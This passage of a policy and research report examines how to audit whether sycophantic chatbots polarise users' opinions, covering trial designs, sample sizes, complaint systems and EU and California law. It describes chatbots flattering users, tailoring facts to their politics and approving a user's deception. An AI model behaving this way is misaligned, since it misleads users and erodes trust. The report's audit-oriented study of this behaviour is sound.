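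Outsiders can sometimes test a system without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving flagged posts down in some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'.

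The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that, compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. However, the margin of error around each estimate extends almost to zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

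The X experiment changed the amount of hostile content directly, whereas the Facebook experiments changed which sources people saw, or in what order, and altered the mix of content only as a side effect. Differences between the sites, the elections and the length of the experiments could also explain why only one of them found an effect. For chatbots, the experiments on opinions suggest that the selection of facts matters more than warmth of tone. A trial that only removed the compliments could therefore find no effect even if sycophancy does polarise people. A browser extension could instead have a second model add the strongest omitted evidence before the answer appears. This wouldn't work in phone apps, and participants in the X experiment had to agree to use only the website.

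Another approach is to use a setting the product already has. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to keep X on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. Researchers could similarly pay people to keep a chatbot's memory on or off, since users can often switch it off themselves. That would test the effects of personalisation without the developer's help.

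Assigning individuals works less well when participants affect one another, which is called interference. If someone with the normal chatbot pastes its answer into a group chat, members with the less sycophantic version read it too. This makes the two trial groups more alike, so the trial understates the effect. The trial also misses any effect that comes from everybody using the same product. With the illustrative multiplier of 1.4 used earlier, a direct effect of 0.02 SD would become nearly 0.03 SD once everyone had the chatbot.

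A staged rollout deals with some of this. A developer can release a new model or memory feature in randomly chosen regions first, and the auditor can compare the early regions with the late ones until the rollout ends. This adds little expense, because the launch is happening anyway. But the gap between the early and late releases has to be long enough for opinions to change, and OpenAI's April 2025 update reached everyone in two days.

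For a longer comparison, the developer can randomly assign whole towns to one version or the other. Neighbours will mostly have the same version, so the difference between towns includes effects that spread from person to person. Friendships and forums that cross town boundaries still make the comparison less accurate.

The audit could also vary the proportion of users who get the normal chatbot, from a quarter in some towns to three-quarters in others. Users within each town would be assigned at random, and the rest would get the less sycophantic version. If people with the less sycophantic version became more polarised in the three-quarter towns than in the quarter towns, the cause would be other people's use of the normal chatbot.

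Auditors can practise such designs cheaply on small artificial networks, but the instructions given to the agents can determine the result. In the experiment with statements about red meat, Gaubert and colleagues also told agents in the all-AI network to follow their own opinion rather than the group's likely consensus. The final variance of opinion was then 0.57 instead of 0.36.

### How many people it takes

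The effect might be very small, so the size of the trial matters a great deal. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling error in both groups' averages. For an effect of 0.02 SD, n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02², or 39,200 people per group, and an effect half that size would require four times as many.

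On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, a shift of 0.02 SD moves each person half a point, which widens the gap between the camps by one point. In the earlier bell-curve example with 100 million adults, a change of this size would put about 550,000 more adults beyond two SDs.

Adjusting for people's answers to the opening surveys can considerably reduce the number of people needed, because most of the variation in their opinions existed before the trial. If those answers explain a share R² of the variance in the final survey, the auditor needs only (1 − R²) times as many people. For the Facebook experiment, with about 11,700 people per group, the simple formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.037 SD, but Nyhan and colleagues report 0.019 SD for affective polarisation in their sample. If adjustment for earlier information accounts for the whole difference, it removed about 73% of the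 variance. With the same reduction, a trial could detect 0.02 SD with about 10,500 people per group.

People who don't stick to their assigned version push the number of participants needed back up. In the X feed study, about 85% of participants said they had kept to their setting most or all of the time. If 15% of each group used the other group's version, the measured effect would shrink to 70% of its true size (0.85 − 0.15), and the trial would need about twice as many people (1/0.7²).

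Randomising by locality is much more expensive. People in the same town read the same local news and talk to each other, so their opinions tend to move together, and the thousandth person surveyed in a town adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people surveyed in each locality and ρ is the correlation between two people from the same locality. With 1,000 people per locality and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The trial then needs about 431,000 people per group, in 431 localities.

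| Design, for an effect of 0.02 SD | People surveyed per group | Localities per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no adjustment for earlier answers | 39,200 | – |
| Individuals, earlier answers explain 73% of the variance | 10,500 | – |
| 1,000 people per locality, correlation 0.01 | 431,000 | 431 |
| 100 people per locality, correlation 0.01 | 78,000 | 780 |
| 1,000 people per locality, correlation 0.001 | 78,000 | 78 |

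Surveying fewer people in more places is better. At a correlation of 0.01, the trial would need at least about 392 localities per group, however many people were surveyed in each. With 100 people surveyed in each, it would need 1,560 localities in total, about half the number of counties in the United States. The developer would have to give everyone in those places the assigned version, but the auditor would only have to survey the sample.

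The relevant correlation is that of the outcome after adjusting for earlier answers. It might well be below 0.01, since towns differ more in what people think than in how their opinions change over six months. A pilot study could measure this correlation, and the table shows that its value could change the size of the trial by a factor of five.

### Months of use, and what remains afterwards

If shifts accumulate, a longer trial will have a larger effect to detect. In the toy model, with a monthly push of 1% and 90% of past movement persisting each month, people are on average about 0.008 SD further out after one month and 0.038 SD after six. By the simple formula, a trial would need about 246,000 people per group to detect the one-month shift, but about 10,700 to detect the six-month shift. Running a six-month trial is therefore far cheaper than recruiting enough people for a one-month trial,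 as long as not too many people drop out.

To measure persistence, the auditor has to put both groups on the same version and keep surveying them. At the end of a trial with two versions, everybody could move to the less sycophantic one. The remaining gap between the groups would then show how much of the movement lasts. After one month, 90% of the gap would be left if the toy model's d is 0.9, and 50% if d is 0.5, but an effect this small makes the two hard to tell apart. After six months, 53% would be left if d is 0.9 and less than 2% if d is 0.5. The late surveys are therefore the most informative, although an auditor short of money would probably cut them first.

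Switching a feature off doesn't always undo its effects. In the X study, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current events, but people who moved the other way did not change measurably. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. They suggest that the Facebook experiments, which also took an algorithm away from existing users, could have missed effects for the same reason.

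The X result is a shift in one direction (the c in the regression), and neither switch affected affective polarisation. But the asymmetry could easily apply to chatbots. Someone may keep reading a news site that a chatbot recommended, or keep an opinion they first formed in a conversation, long after the chatbot stops flattering them. Removing sycophancy for people who have used a chatbot for three years may therefore show little. An auditor should also recruit people who are new to chatbots, or who have just switched on a memory feature, and randomise which version they get from the start, although new users are getting harder to find as chatbots spread.

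### Several providers

The results of a trial of one company's product may not apply to the others. The Facebook and X results differ, probably in part because the sites differ. Grok and ChatGPT also recommended quite different news outlets to the same simulated users. An auditor should therefore test several chatbots with the same survey questions and the same definition of a political conversation, and in the same months so that an election or a war affects all the results equally.

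Comparing two providers takes more people than testing one, because each provider's effect is a difference between two groups, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the sampling variance. To detect a difference of 0.02 SD between two chatbots' effects, the auditor would need about 78,400 people in each of four groups.

Some effects would not show up in any single provider's data. If conservatives chose Grok and liberals chose ChatGPT, each company could truthfully report that its own users had grown more alike, even though the two groups had moved further apart. To detect this, the auditor needs a sample of the whole population, including people who use several chatbots and people who use none.

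### Deciding in advance what would count

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating audits as a statistical problem. The auditor specifies a limit that a deployed system must respect, then continuously monitors the system and estimates the risk that it has exceeded the limit. The paper also says that audits of large-scale impact often need to follow people over time. Its examples come mostly from fairness, where the system's own decisions contain much of the evidence. For polarisation, the evidence is in people's opinions, so continuous monitoring would require regular surveys as well as software that tracks the chatbot's output.

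The limit has to be precise, as Vadlamani and colleagues show with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score meant the same risk for every group. A similar dispute could arise if a chatbot persuaded everyone to move to 80 on a 100-point attitude scale. A critic could object that attitudes had become more extreme, and the company could reply that the gap between people had shrunk.

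An auditor could avoid this by publishing the measure and the decision rule before the trial. Suppose the limit is an outward shift of 0.02 SD. With 39,200 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.014 SD. If the estimate is 0.04, the whole range is above the limit and the developer has to act. If the estimate is zero, the whole range is below the limit and the chatbot passes. If the estimate is 0.02, the true value could be on either side of the limit, so the trial continues. Without the rule, the developer and a critic could disagree about whether that third result was a pass or a failure.

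Auditors also need a rule for checking results repeatedly. If an auditor looks at the accumulating data ten times and raises the alarm whenever the result passes the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. Nyhan and colleagues examined 272 subgroup results for their main outcomes, of which about 14 would pass a 5% threshold by chance, but none passed after they corrected for the number of tests. They had also agreed to end the experiment early if it changed certain measures of participants' welfare much more than expected, and a chatbot trial would need a similar safeguard.

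### Why complaints would not reveal it

Waiting for users to report problems would be far cheaper. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal way to do this. People affected by an AI system report bad experiences, an administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns trigger action. The proposal is modelled on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report in that system doesn't prove that a vaccine caused harm, but an unusual number of reports of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine can justify an investigation. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

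The method suits some harms of sycophancy. Dai and colleagues use the April 2025 GPT-4o update as an example, though they think users' complaints about it succeeded partly by luck, because flattery is easy to show in a funny screenshot. Reports of people sinking into spiritual delusions over weeks spread less well and led to no comparable response. A formal system could collect such reports, including from relatives, who often notice the delusions first.

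Polarisation is different because users wouldn't notice it. Heart inflammation sends people to a doctor, but becoming slightly surer about immigration feels like learning something. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people enjoyed talking to sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased. The people affected therefore wouldn't send any reports for an administrator to combine.

The number of complaints could even be misleading. The same participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, so if a developer made its chatbot challenge users more often, reports of political bias might rise while polarisation fell. A developer that tried to minimise complaints would then end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

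Cha's proposal has the same gap. It calls for auditing at the level of interaction, so that users can say what harms them as their relationship with a chatbot develops, and it deliberately covers only harms that users can identify themselves and feel bad about. Cha notes that users' judgement can change, as when someone who at first likes food recommendations that fit their culture later finds them stereotyped. People might likewise look back on months of agreement and feel that the chatbot had humoured them. An auditor could encourage them to reconsider by showing them how the same chatbot answered someone with opposite views, then asking whether they still thought the answer they received was fair. This would show only what people think of the answers, so the auditor would still have to measure their opinions separately.

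### Cost, and the chance of finding nothing

If each survey costs $5 and everyone answers four, survey payments come to about $1.6 million for the trial with 39,200 people per group, about $3.1 million for the one with 780 localities per group, and about $17 million for the one with 431. The $5 price is an assumption, and the totals leave out engineering, ethical review and the expense of keeping an old model running. A large developer could still afford the smaller trials, and it already has the means to assign versions at random.

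The work can also proceed in stages. Replaying questions with swapped histories needs no surveys, and a trial with individuals needs no cooperation from whole towns. The trial by locality makes most sense once the individual trial has found something, because the remaining question is then how far the effect spreads. But if people influence each other so strongly that both groups change together, the individual trial will find little and the larger one will never happen. Varying the proportion of users in even a few dozen towns would give some warning of such influence, though it would detect only large effects.

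A more serious objection is that the trial would probably find nothing, as the Facebook experiments did. That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because although Nyhan and colleagues could detect small effects within their sample, they claim to rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more for Facebook users in general, six times the size considered here. Unlike a feed of other people's posts, a chatbot also writes its answer for one reader. Still, the evidence on ordinary chatbots suggests that the effect may be zero or even negative. A trial that found a narrower gap among users would be just as useful, since it would give developers a reason to be careful about changes that might reverse it.

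A trial would miss a real effect if too few of its participants discussed politics with the chatbot. If only one in ten did, an effect of 0.02 SD on those people would shrink to 0.002 SD when averaged over all participants, and detecting it would take 3.9 million people per group. The auditor can avoid this by recruiting people who already ask chatbots about politics and identifying them before random assignment. The result would then apply only to those people, and the auditor would need a separate survey to find out how many of them there are.

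## Who could carry out such an audit, and what should follow from it

No single group can currently run a full audit of a chatbot's effect on opinion. The developer can randomly assign users to different versions and has records of their conversations, but it earns money from the product. University researchers don't have that financial interest, but they can't see the conversations or change the chatbot. The law gives outsiders some access, although much of the law deals with catastrophes rather than gradual changes in opinion.

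### Who holds what

Vadlamani and colleagues classify auditors by how much of a system they can inspect. A company's staff usually have "white-box" access, which includes the model's internals and training data. Trusted outside auditors have partial access, and regulators have partial or full access. Academics, campaign groups and users have "black-box" access, so they can only ask questions and read the answers.

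For detecting polarisation, access to a chatbot's users matters more than access to the model's internals, because even a complete inspection of the model would not show whether users' opinions had changed.

| | What they can contribute | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Random assignment, conversation logs, a record of model changes | Independence |
| Auditors paid by the developer | Checks on the company's documents and tests | Freedom from a client who can replace them |
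| Regulators | Legal power to demand information and impose fines | Experience of running opinion trials |
| Academic researchers | Surveys, simulated users, freedom to publish | Logs, stored user profiles, random assignment |
| Users | Their own chat histories | Any view of what the chatbot tells other people |

Competition makes developers less likely to volunteer. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which companies gain from releasing models quickly and have little reason to study long-term risks. A company that ran a trial alone would also struggle to convince anyone of a reassuring result. The first paper on Facebook's chronological feed left out Meta's 63 temporary changes to the normal feed, even though outside academics worked on the project.

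It would be sensible for the developer to assign the versions and log every change to them, and for an independent team to set the measures in advance, survey the participants and publish the results without needing permission. The developer would then not see participants' answers about politics.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, comes closest to requiring such an audit. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot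 on the list. OpenAI will have to pay for an outside audit every year and give approved researchers access to data, and it risks fines of up to 6% of its global annual revenue for violations.

Effects on opinion can fall within the DSA's scope even if they aren't catastrophic. Companies must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*, 2024). They must also assess effects on mental well-being, which might include the lower satisfaction with friends that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The duty covers lawful content, so it could apply to answers that are accurate but selective. But the law doesn't define a negative effect on civic discourse, and a company could argue that sharper disagreement is a normal part of democracy.

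It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. Otherwise, the assessment might cover an answer about immigration only if ChatGPT searched the web to produce it.

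X has already shown how a company can use this ambiguity. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X did not assess its chatbot Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission is investigating X over sexualised images that Grok generated, and a clear ruling on what counts as a related system would also help settle the question for ChatGPT.

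Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) also requires a company to carry out an assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. A new memory feature could well qualify, and so could a change of personality like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, although OpenAI would presumably have called that update a routine improvement.

### What DSA audits and data access provide

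The yearly audits are weaker than they sound. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes a system that relies on companies assessing themselves, and finds the system's record in recent Romanian, German and Polish elections sobering. Reich and Calabrese (2025) argue in *Beyond Disinformation* that companies have also paid too little attention to their own effects on democracy.

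Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", and its auditor replied that the company hadn't shown that its safeguards worked. But *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors declined to judge subjects under official investigation, because regulators had information that the auditors lacked. If the Commission investigated ChatGPT's effect on an election, the auditor might skip that subject. An audit of chatbots' effects on opinion would also need the same measure every time, and several companies, including Meta and TikTok, have changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to compare one year with the next.

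Some of the reports are getting closer to covering the social effects of chatbots. Google's latest assessment added the risk of unhealthy relationships with them. But the first audited report on ChatGPT is probably more than a year away. The Commission designated the first group of services in April 2023, and their audits appeared in late 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's audit would appear around spring 2028.

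Data access may prove more useful than the audits. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request data to study systemic risks and to check whether a company's countermeasures work. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on how answers to political questions vary with users' stored profiles, or for the results of earlier A/B tests. Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the interface, which excludes private conversations.

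Neither right allows a researcher to assign users to different versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI can't hand over survey answers it never collected. Researchers could therefore use the DSA to get evidence about the chatbot, but they would still have to recruit participants, get their consent and ask for their opinions.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act also covers "systemic risk", but defines it differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk may involve negative effects on "the society as a whole", which seems broad enough to include polarisation. But it must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

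Sycophancy fits this condition badly, because small models are sycophantic too, including the three-billion-parameter Llama model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained. A lawyer could argue that only advanced models are persuasive and popular enough to affect a whole society. But in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Act's safety code wanted the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

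The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for those companies to comply. It lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

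A sycophantic chatbot closely matches the parts of that definition about personalised targeting, conversations over several turns, and people who can't reasonably detect the influence. The word "strategic" is harder to apply, because neither a chatbot that agrees with everyone nor its developer has a plan to move opinion in any direction. The case for including such a chatbot would be stronger if a company knew that it was polarising people and kept it that way because users came back more often.

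Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and public mental health. A company could put polarisation on its own list, but the code doesn't oblige it to conclude that the risk is systemic. Raman and colleagues criticise the code for putting "serious incidents and malfunctions" ahead of the aggregate effects of biased answers. That criticism also applies to polarisation, which would involve no incident to report.

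Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would allow a serious investigation of sycophancy, but only if the Commission accepted that the harm fell within the Act.

A further law in July made the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the starting point for these systems. It adds that officials may use information gathered under either the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So if a DSA audit found that ChatGPT was polarising people, OpenAI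 could apparently stop officials from using the finding in a case under the AI Act.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to hire an independent auditor. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even large effects on opinion fall outside this definition because they build up over millions of conversations.

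### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to embedded third-party evaluators, one of three proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other two were for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Because the commitment is part of a plan to control how fast AI advances, the evaluators will probably not start by studying effects on public opinion.

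Somebody who works inside an AI company could be well placed to study the society-wide effects of sycophantic chatbots, because they might see A/B tests and a history of model changes that academics can't. To audit effects on users' opinions, they would also need terms that let them survey users and publish unwelcome results.

### Behavioural audits before release

Cheng and colleagues, who ran the experiments on apologies and personal conflicts, have called for behavioural audits of models before release. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, their senior author, Dan Jurafsky, says sycophancy is a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight".

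One good argument for their proposal is that users can't do the checking themselves. Participants in the study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. The models seldom told people outright that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

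An audit before release would catch much of this. The auditor could measure how often a model approves of lies or forged signatures, compare its answers with human advice, and swap users' histories to see whether the model changes the facts it gives to suit the user.

But the audit would test the model before anyone had used the product for months, so it would miss gradual changes in people's opinions. It would also miss sycophancy that develops as the model's memory of each user grows. The audit is therefore a sensible minimum for advice on personal conflicts, where single answers contain much of the evidence, but it is weaker for polarisation.

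### The dispute over remedies

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what a developer should do with it. One concern is that a less sycophantic chatbot will pull everyone towards a centre that somebody has to define. Burn-Murdoch presents the pull towards moderate, expert opinion as a welcome contrast with social media, but in his analysis the centre differed between products, with Grok's further right than ChatGPT's.

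The best argument against such a pull towards the centre is that the centre can be wrong. Votes for women were once a radical demand, and a chatbot that gently moved everyone towards mainstream opinion in 1880 would have delayed them. The models by Qiu and colleagues and by Acemoglu and colleagues support this worry, because in both a shared AI can lead a whole population to the same error.

Some divergence is also legitimate. Two people can accept the same evidence about immigration and wages and still want different policies, because one gives more weight to low-paid workers and the other to migrants. If a chatbot helps them see what they each value, their views may move further apart without either being misled. Raman and colleagues take a related position on fairness, arguing that nobody can prescribe the right outcome for a system with so many uses. They would instead require companies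 to evaluate their systems and disclose information about their users and personalisation.

Privacy is a further objection, because finding out whether a chatbot panders requires recording users' politics. A file linking their politics to private conversations would be valuable to campaigns, hackers and governments. Raman and colleagues warn that disclosure can do harm when it reveals sensitive information. EU law treats political opinions as a special category of personal data. The July 2026 law lets more companies process such data to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary, and for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. It is doubtful whether pandering to both sides qualifies, so an auditor would be safer relying on participants' explicit consent.

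Official supervision also faces political opposition. The US administration is pressing the EU to scale back enforcement of the DSA, which it regards as censorship. The strongest version of the censorship objection is that a government able to penalise companies for their chatbots' effect on opinion could use that power to protect its own popularity.

On the other side, a chatbot's default behaviour already affects what people read about politics, even if nobody audits it. The European Commission's election guidelines treat search engines as important venues for shaping public opinion and voter behaviour, which is the reason for the duty to assess them. Developers choose a chatbot's training signals, its standing instructions and what it remembers. If nobody measures the results, those choices will depend mainly on what keeps users satisfied. Without audits, a few companies therefore keep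 the influence over opinion that critics don't want governments to have.

This last argument is a convincing case for measurement, but it doesn't justify any particular remedy. Measuring polarisation doesn't require agreement about where the centre is. Putting the midpoint at 40 instead of 50 would change the estimate of the shift that both camps share, but not h, the regression's measure of extra outward movement. People would still have to decide how large an h is acceptable, and on which questions. A growing gap over whether unemployment rose last year is much harder to defend than one over how generous benefits should be.

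The least contentious remedy would be to stop a chatbot from changing its facts, or its confidence in them, to suit the user's politics. Developers could prevent chatbots from using stored profiles to answer political questions. The DSA already requires services with recommender systems to offer an option without profiling, though it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as recommendations. Cheng's team also found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. This is easy to try, but a more critical tone may not change which facts the model selects, so developers should test its effect on people's opinions before relying on it.
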